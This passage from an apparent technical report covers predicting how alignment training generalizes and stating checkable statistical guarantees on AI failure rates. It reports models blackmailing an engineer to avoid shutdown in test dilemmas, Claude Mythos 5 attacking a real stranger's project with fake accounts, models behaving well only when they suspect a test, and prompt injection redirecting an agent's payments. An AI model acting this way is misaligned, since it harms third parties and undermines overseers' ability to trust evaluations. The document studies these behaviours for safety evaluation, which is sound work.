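The prediction uses only the model from before the harmful tuning. Li and colleagues compute the average activation over the tuning prompts and measure how far each test prompt's activation is from that average, using one minus the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Then they tune the model, collect its answers and have GPT-5.4 score each for evil from 0 to 100. If the theory is right, test prompts closer to the average should get answers with higher evil scores.

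The test used 822 real user prompts in 12 combinations of model and tuning data. The average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as the distance grew. For the same models without the harmful tuning, it was −0.07. This is good evidence that the spread follows how similar prompts are in the model's internal representations.

However, the correlation of −0.73 overstates how strong the relationship is for single prompts. The researchers sorted prompts by distance and correlated the averages of groups of up to 20, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If that variation were independent noise, a correlation of only about −0.23 for single prompts could produce −0.73 for groups of 20, and distance would explain around 5% of the differences between prompts. The researchers also report the layer with the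 best correlation in each setting, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

Distance from the training data may be partly a stand-in for how open-ended a prompt is. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer tended to be closer to the training data, and an open-ended question gives a model more room to give an evil answer. That explanation doesn't work for the insecure code dataset, where the researchers found no such link.

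The predictor works poorly when only the wording of a question changes. Li and colleagues made 100 paraphrases of each of eight questions and tested three tuned models. The correlations with distance were −0.23, −0.03 and +0.07. Even adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the evil score. In four models, the average spread between versions of the same question was 52 to 74 points, and distance hardly predicted these changes either.

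A direction fitted by regression did better. The researchers chose the one in the original model's activations that best predicted the tuned model's evil scores on the 822 prompts. Its correlations were 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases and 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens. But this method needs hundreds of scored answers from the tuned model, so developers can't use it before tuning.

### Predicting the effect of one value on another

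Developers often want to instil a value, such as honesty, and would like to know what else the tuning will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (October 2026) studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave. They tuned separate copies of four models on each of 49 values, using both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and tested each copy on all 66.

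The test scenarios set two values against each other, so that the model had to choose an action that favoured one of them. Let $a$ be the average score for following a value before tuning and $a'$ the score afterwards. The effect is

$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a} \;\text{ if the score rises, and }\; \frac{a'-a}{a} \;\text{ if it falls.}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap, so $G = 0.5$. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives $-0.5$.

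To predict $G$, Liu and colleagues ran the model on answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, then took the difference between the average activations, much as one computes the refusal direction. They then measured how similar these directions were for each pair of values. For the best methods using activations, the rank correlation between similarity and $G$ was 0.45. It was 0.05 when they compared written descriptions of the values instead. Two values with similar descriptions can therefore have quite different effects in training.

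Similarity measures could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. The best methods reached roughly half that maximum.

The same measurements modestly predicted robustness. Liu and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted messages that went against those values into its conversations. Models trained on sets of more similar values, as measured by activations, were more likely to keep to those values, with a correlation of 0.43.

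All these results are averages over many scenarios for each value. Before an expensive training run, a developer might learn from them that training for empathy is likely to weaken truthfulness, but not which questions the model will answer untruthfully.

### From one subject to another

A more accurate method uses measured behaviour instead of activations. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, 2026) tuned five models to give unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about others, such as cooking or home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. They also varied settings such as the learning rate and the amount of data.

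Let $p$ be the rate of bad answers in the training subject and $p'$ the rate in a new one. The two rates roughly follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p') = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, so that the points fall near a straight line. Each pair of subjects has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but different models share approximately the same line. In the main experiments, all 14 pairs of subjects had an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, which means that the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the transformed rates.

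When Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted the lines to four models and predicted the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was one of the worst exceptions. When models trained on extreme sports were tested on medicine, its slope $\beta$ was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. A line fitted to the other four would have greatly overestimated how much its medical advice worsened as its sports advice did.

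The slope matters a lot at low failure rates. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, and assumes the line is exact.

| Bad answers in the training subject | Predicted bad answers in the new subject |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

Here, cutting failures a hundredfold in the training subject, from 10% to 0.1%, cuts them only elevenfold in the new one. The prediction is also sensitive to $\alpha$ at low failure rates, and an error of 0.3 in either direction could put the last figure anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. These lines come from models trained to behave badly, and nobody has shown that they hold for refusal training at such low rates.

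Ordinary settings had little effect on the slope, but the choice of which layers to train sometimes mattered. Training only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice gave a slope of 0.37 for home repairs, while training only the first three gave 0.63. For sycophancy, the choice made almost no difference.

The main practical limitation is that fitting a line requires bad-answer rates for several models in both subjects. A fitted line can save developers from repeating every test on every new model, but it cannot predict the bad-answer rate in a subject that nobody has tested.

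### Training on reasons

The shared lines held when developers changed the settings but kept the same kind of data. With different data, a test score may no longer predict behaviour elsewhere, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop its models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one of these tests, a model facing shutdown could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

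| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model helps them think it through. These conversations involve no tools and no threats to the model, so they resemble the test much less than the other training data does. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data.

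Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like cases didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall audit result. Two models with nearly the same test score could therefore behave quite differently outside the test. Training on test-like cases had made the score a worse predictor of that behaviour.

They believe that explaining why an action is right generalizes better than demonstrating it. One experiment supports this fairly directly. As a last step in making the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. Without that step, harmful actions stayed at 19%, even though the conversations covered the same dilemmas. But rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once, so the reasons might not fully explain the result.

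The coverage of the safety training also mattered. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools, whereas the dilemmas gave the model tools to use. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed those tools in training. Kutasov and colleagues think that models fall back on habits from pretraining where safety training has gaps. They also caution that a score of 0% on these tests does not guarantee safe behaviour in all situations.

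Earlier training can also change the outcome. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. No method that uses only the tuning prompts could predict that difference.

### How far does good training usually carry?

Lindsey (December 2026) was more pessimistic about the same company's models in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judging that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than a measured failure rate, but Lindsey's team studies what happens inside these models and has investigated several cases of misbehaviour. It is consistent with the advice-data results, which show only that some training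 can generalize widely.

An October study of a much smaller model seems more encouraging at first. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on opinion surveys to match the whole distribution of human answers. If 54% of Americans chose an option, the model was meant to give it a probability of 54%. The average distance between the model's distribution and the human one fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on training questions and to 0.13 on new questions from the same surveys, so nearly all the improvement carried over.

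Jo then trained on one topic at a time and tested on seven others, including religion, politics and technology. Training on almost any topic improved the match on all the others. The gains were largest between related topics, for example from politics to trust in institutions.

Some of this transfer may have little to do with opinions. Making the original model less confident by the same amount on every question reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, about half the reduction that tuning achieved. A model could learn to be less confident from questions on any topic. All the questions were also multiple-choice, so the format never changed.

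The effects outside the surveys were harder to foresee, and measuring only the transfer between survey topics would have given no warning of them. The survey model got worse at multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. A second version, tuned on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, got better at them, but it often stopped its jokes before the punchline and cut off about a third of its stories. Jo offers explanations for these changes but didn't test them.

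### Could a predictor replace coverage?

The theorems for shifted prompts assume that the training data cover the new source in some way, for instance through a limit on the density ratio. A predictor could replace that assumption only if it gave an upper limit on the failure rate, and a correlation doesn't do that. Suppose a predictor ranks 100 languages by risk and puts 99 in the right order, but lists the most dangerous one as the safest. Its rank correlation is still 0.94, higher than any average that Li and colleagues or Liu and colleagues report.

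Distance could provide a limit with one further assumption. If the failure rate can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance $d$ between two prompts' activations, then a tested prompt $x_0$ limits the failure rate at a new prompt $x$:

$$p(x) \le p(x_0) + L\,d(x, x_0).$$

But someone would have to establish $L$ for a real network, and none of these studies does. Even if $L = 1$ and a tested prompt never fails, a failure limit of 0.1% would hold only for prompts within a distance of 0.001 from it. This approach would replace the assumption about coverage with one about smoothness that is at least as hard to check.

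The other option is to validate a predictor by experiment. Developers would have to settle on the method, including the layer, before seeing any results, and score prompts individually instead of in groups. They would also have to leave out whole languages, subjects and training methods while building the predictor. The key measure would be the failure rate among prompts the predictor marked as safe. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 such prompts with no failures.

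To trust the predictor on new sources, developers would also need a representative sample of sources, much as Aligned-PAC learning needs a representative sample of requirements. If they drew 62 sources at random from a large collection, checked 3,000 answers from each and found no failures, they could be 95% confident that the 0.1% limit holds for at least 95% of the sources in the collection. People or very accurate judges would have to check all 186,000 answers. None of the studies comes close to this.

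Predictors are already good enough to help developers decide where to test first. Even a correlation of 0.45 could help them pick the 10 values most likely to suffer from a training run, and a wrong prediction would only waste some tests. But an attacker can exploit wrong predictions by searching for prompts that the predictor marks as safe and the model answers badly. An easy way to start would be to add random tokens to the end of a question.

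## How should a guarantee about unseen prompts be stated?

The claim "Our assistant gives harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time" may be true, but nobody could check it because it doesn't specify which version of the assistant it describes, which prompts people sent or who decided what was harmful. A complete statement needs seven parts, shown in the table for an imaginary company whose assistant answers customers' questions.

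| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | A numbered version of the model, with the company's own system prompt, search tool and output filter, and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer |
| Prompt source and sampling | All single messages that customers sent in October; 3,000 of them, drawn at random, with one answer to each |
| Failure and judge | Practical help with anything on a published list of forbidden subjects; a named judge model, which people checked on a sample of answers |
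| Bound and confidence | A failure rate of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | Later messages resemble October's; the judge misses few failures; nobody used the 3,000 prompts to develop the system |
| Exclusions | Images, longer conversations, and prompts that someone chooses to cause a failure |
| Changes that end its validity | A new model, system prompt, tool or filter; a launch in another country or language |

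Settings that look minor belong in the description of the system. Changing only the system prompt changed Claude Fable 5.1's measured failure rate by a factor of about eleven. The length limit can matter too. In their component-translation experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of one model's answers, and that this share varied by 6.8 percentage points between language combinations. They raised the limit to 4,096 because a judge can't find harm in the part of an answer that was cut off. Two of their models ran under general names, and the providers returned no version number, so the results for those two apply to whatever the companies were running under those names on 24 October 2026.

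Automatic checks can also exclude prompts without anyone intending it. Of the 300 requests in that experiment, 45 came from a benchmark's copyright category, and none of the 45 passed every check. The results therefore don't cover copyright requests, but a reader couldn't tell that from the total of 190 remaining requests.

### No failures on 3,000 prompts

Suppose the company's judge finds no failures in the 3,000 answers. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, and for any higher rate it would be smaller. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. When a test on $n$ independent prompts finds no failures, this 95% upper bound is approximately $3/n$.

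Across 100 million such prompts, the limit allows 100,000 failures. To limit them to 100 with the same confidence, the company would need to test about 3 million prompts without a failure. One failure among the 3,000 would have raised the limit to 0.16%, and three would have raised it to 0.26%.

The prompts must also be independent draws. If the 3,000 answers came from 100 prompts, with 30 answers to each, the company has only 100 draws from its customers' messages. The sample then supports only the claim that at most about 3% of prompts produce a failure when sampled 30 times. The average failure rate could be nearly as high, because a model that always fails on 2.9% of prompts and never on the rest would have about a 5% chance of passing. Repeated answers can't replace new prompts, though they help show whether failures are scattered or concentrated.

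An imperfect judge raises the limit further. The test limits only the failures the judge catches, so if it catches 90% of them, the 0.1% limit becomes $0.1\%/0.9$, or about 0.11%. But the catch rate is itself an estimate. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, the main judge caught 14 of the 15 answers that people considered harmful. With so few examples, its true catch rate could be as low as about 72%, which would make the limit 0.14%. The 0.1% and 72% figures each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the combined limit is only 90%. The correction also assumes that the judge misses failures of every kind about equally. If it can't recognise harmful chemistry at all, any number of such failures could go undetected.

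A random sample from October's log supports a conclusion only about October's log. To extend that conclusion to November, the company has to assume that November's messages will be similar, or draw a new sample. None of these figures covers prompts that an adversary chooses.

### Testing twice on the same prompts

Now suppose the test did find three failures. The developers train the model on those three prompts, rerun the test and find none. They can't claim the 0.1% limit, because they fitted the new model to the test. They have shown that it handles those three prompts, but its failure rate on new prompts might have hardly changed, and the original test only limited the old model's rate to 0.26%.

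Choosing among finished versions causes a similar problem, even if nobody trains on the test prompts. A version with a true failure rate just above 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. If a team tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team would then release that version with a false guarantee.

As with the candidate models in learning theory, the team can correct for this by dividing the allowed 5% by 20. A clean test then supports a failure rate of at most 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The correction works even if the developers build each version after the previous one fails, as long as they learn only that it failed and stop at the first version that passes. If they see which prompts caused the failures, they could react in a huge number of ways, so dividing by 20 is no longer enough. Testing on a fresh sample is usually simpler than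 making this correction.

Adjusting the system prompt, the filter or the judge's instructions after seeing the results also counts as reuse. A complete statement should therefore give the number of earlier tests on the same prompts and what the developers learned from them.

### What conformal methods promise

So far, the company has tested a finished system. Conformal methods instead use a sample to choose one of the system's settings, such as how strict its filter should be, and come with a guarantee for the result. They work with any model because the assumption they rely on, exchangeability, is about the data. It means that every ordering of the sample and the new case together is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but next month's prompts may not be exchangeable with the sample.

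Conformal prediction, the original method, produces a set or range of possible answers. Suppose a doctor has a formula that predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and data from 99 past patients that weren't used to make the formula. The doctor sorts the formula's 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. If the patients are exchangeable, a new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time.

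Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea from a missed range to other kinds of loss. For a chatbot, the loss could be 1 if the system releases a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Making the filter stricter can only reduce this loss. Given $n$ calibration prompts with judged answers, developers choose the least strict filter for which

$$\frac{\text{harmful answers released} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

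where $\alpha$ is the target. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result on the new prompt. The proof uses the fact that the new prompt is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is at most their average. With 3,000 prompts and a target of 0.1%, the filter may release two harmful answers.

This promise is weaker than the company's 95% bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation averages over both the calibration data and the new case. Suppose the unfiltered model fails often enough for the target to matter, and no two answers get the same filter score. Then about 42% of calibration samples would lead to a filter with a true failure rate above 0.1%, and the lower rates from the other samples would keep the average on target. To be 95% confident that their own filter's true failure rate is at most 0.1%,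 the developers would have to make it strict enough to block every harmful calibration answer.

The guaranteed failure rate is also calculated over all requests, including those the system declines to answer. If the filter withholds 90% of answers, a failure rate of 0.1% over all requests means 1% of the released answers are harmful. Developers can't simply use the rate among released answers as the loss, because that rate can rise when the filter becomes stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way.

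Other versions score how reliable each claim in a long answer seems and use the scores to filter the claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the remaining text may not be very useful, and that asking a language model to repair it can reintroduce false claims.

### A conformal limit for tool calls

An AI agent that pays an invoice fills in fields such as the amount and the account number. Hidden text in an email could make the agent enter a thief's account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to block fields that outside text seems to have influenced.

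A low average violation rate can hide the most dangerous errors. In one set of tests, only about 12% of fields specified a target, such as a recipient or an account. A 1% limit over all fields would therefore allow violations in about 8% of target fields if no other fields had violations. On one benchmark, a filter with a 10% overall limit had a violation rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every target field that an attacker had changed.

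One solution is to set a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% limit for targets, the average violation rates for six models were between 0.0% and 0.3%, but the thresholds left the agents with utility scores of only 9.4% to 14.9%. These results also relied on a detection score computed using the attacker's text, which a real system wouldn't have.

Rare types of field were harder to protect. With $n$ calibration examples, the lowest limit that the method can guarantee is $1/(n+1)$, so a 0.1% limit requires at least 999 examples. For passwords and other credentials, the researchers had at most 22 examples in any calibration set. The lowest possible limits for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model, so the researchers had to pool credentials with other rare types.

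Rahman and colleagues sensibly use the word "certificate" only if the new data are exchangeable with the calibration data or they have recalibrated. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, thresholds from one dataset missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers to another. Even without a shift, the best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets between 5% and 20%.

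### Why the promise can't cover each prompt

A guarantee of 95% accuracy across a doctor's patients could still leave every patient under 25 with a wrong prediction, as long as older patients get better than 95%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to ask whether a distribution-free guarantee, which assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, could instead hold for each patient. Earlier theorems had shown that this is essentially impossible for continuous measurements, because a method with such a guarantee must give prediction ranges of infinite average length.

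A similar argument applies to prompts, although they are text rather than continuous measurements. Suppose a prompt is so rare that 3,000 random draws practically never include it, and two models differ only in that one always fails on this prompt and the other never does. Tests of the two models will almost always give the same results, so a procedure based on those tests will certify the prompt about equally often for both. If it may wrongly certify the prompt for the unsafe model at most 5% of the time, it can certify the prompt for the safe model at most about 5% of the time.

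Certified systems such as VALID and consensus sampling avoid this problem because their guarantees rest on the models' own probabilities instead of test results.

Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, which must hold for every group that makes up at least a certain share of the population. This is almost as difficult. To guarantee 95% accuracy in every possible group of at least 10%, a method can do essentially no better than guaranteeing 99.5% accuracy overall. For the chatbot, limiting the failure rate to 0.1% in every possible group that makes up at least 1% of prompts would require an overall limit of 0.001%, which would take about 300,000 prompts without a failure to establish.

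### Results by language and format

Naming the groups in advance requires far fewer prompts. If the company wants a 0.1% limit in each of ten languages, with 95% confidence in all ten limits at once, it needs about 5,300 prompts in each language, or 53,000 in total, with no failures. An overall sample can't provide this. If only 30 of the 3,000 prompts were in Swahili, finding no failures would support a limit of only 9.5% on the Swahili failure rate.

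Comparisons between languages can be more reliable than the failure rates. In a pilot for the component-translation experiment, replacing the judge raised Gemini's overall measured rate of harmful answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. The estimated effect of translating the harmful part of a request changed much less, from 11.5 percentage points to 9.9. A company that changes its judge should therefore rescore the old answers with the new judge before saying that its model has become safer or less safe.

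Results also need to be reported separately for each format, because a model that answers a question correctly can still do the wrong thing in a long task. The UK government's AI Security Institute encountered this problem in July 2026 after giving Claude Mythos 5 the task of breaking into a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to push for the code's approval.

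According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The tested system lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models, so this result doesn't measure how often those models fail.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes how AISI's researchers later replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes on the task. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. Even after the researchers added a section telling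 it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A safety test made up of direct questions would have missed the model's willingness to continue the attack.

### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges, running each challenge two to five times per model. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model held back, they looked for the reason in its written reasoning.

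| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
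| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall from 60% to zero in Anthropic's models to better alignment, because the newer models may have behaved well only when they suspected a test. Those models were much more likely than the older ones to suspect that the challenge was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

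A little algebra shows why this matters. Let $q$ be the share of test prompts that a model recognises as tests, $f_r$ its failure rate on those and $f_u$ its failure rate on the others. The test measures

$$q f_r + (1-q) f_u.$$

Prompts in real use contain few signs of a test, so the model's failure rate on them will be close to $f_u$. Suppose the model recognises 95% of test prompts, never fails on those and fails on 2% of the rest. The measured failure rate is 0.1%, but the rate in use is 2%, even if the test prompts are realistic in every other way.

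The ratio in the density-ratio rule is 20 here, because prompts that the model doesn't recognise as tests are 20 times as common in use as in the test. If the model recognises every test prompt, the ratio is infinite and the rule gives no limit, however many prompts the company tries.

Nobody can reliably count the prompts that a model doesn't recognise. Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned an alignment test while working, but when the researchers later asked what the challenge was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have given it the idea, or it may have suspected a test earlier without writing that down.

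GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt might attack more readily than it would in real use, so Astra's 32% attack rate could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because models in the real incidents had also wrongly claimed that their targets were simulated.

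The 0% for Opus 5.5 comes from 300 runs, but these covered only 100 challenges, three times each. So even if test recognition played no part, AISI can be 95% confident only that, as with the 100 prompts, at most about 3% of similar challenges would lead the model to attempt an attack at least once in three runs. The 0% for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring, because the model held back mainly due to practical obstacles and a real target might be easier to attack.

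More realistic tests reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which AISI simulated coding work in an AI laboratory. None of the tested models could reliably distinguish the simulation's records from records of real use. A statement about unseen prompts should report a check like this, along with how often the model mentioned a test. Neither gives an exact value for $q$, but a reader can see whether the problem is likely to be large.

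### Claims in published safety reports

The same AISI study found "no confirmed instances of research sabotage" by four leading models. That wording is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the models don't sabotage research. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do some of the work, which left fewer opportunities for sabotage. UK AISI also warns that its methods might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when it is confident of success.

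Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

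The search was impressively large, but its result depends on how many incidents it would miss. The only published evidence on this is that it found all four known incidents. If unknown incidents resemble those four, and nobody designed the search around the four, Anthropic can be 95% confident only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. Anthropic can therefore write that the search found no other cases, but it would need better evidence to write that there were none.

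OpenAI makes a broader claim about GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues write in their paper's summary that safe-completion training, which rewards answers for being both safe and helpful, "improves safety (especially on dual-use prompts)". Dual-use prompts have both legitimate and harmful applications. The evidence comes from four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Real prompts are a good choice because they are less likely than invented ones to look like a test.

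The paper makes two comparisons, and neither fully supports the general claim. GPT-5 and the older o3 differ in their training data, architecture and overall ability, so the training method can't take all the credit for differences in safety. The other comparison uses two models similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. It isolates the effect of the method much better, but not in GPT-5 itself. A more accurate version of the claim would be longer:

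> We compared two models similar to o4-mini, which we intended to differ only in their safety training. We collected four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model judged the answers. On dual-use prompts, the model with safe-completion training gave safe answers more often than the model with refusal training. The two were about equally safe on malicious prompts. These results do not set an upper limit on GPT-5's failure rate or cover prompts that an attacker chooses after studying the model.
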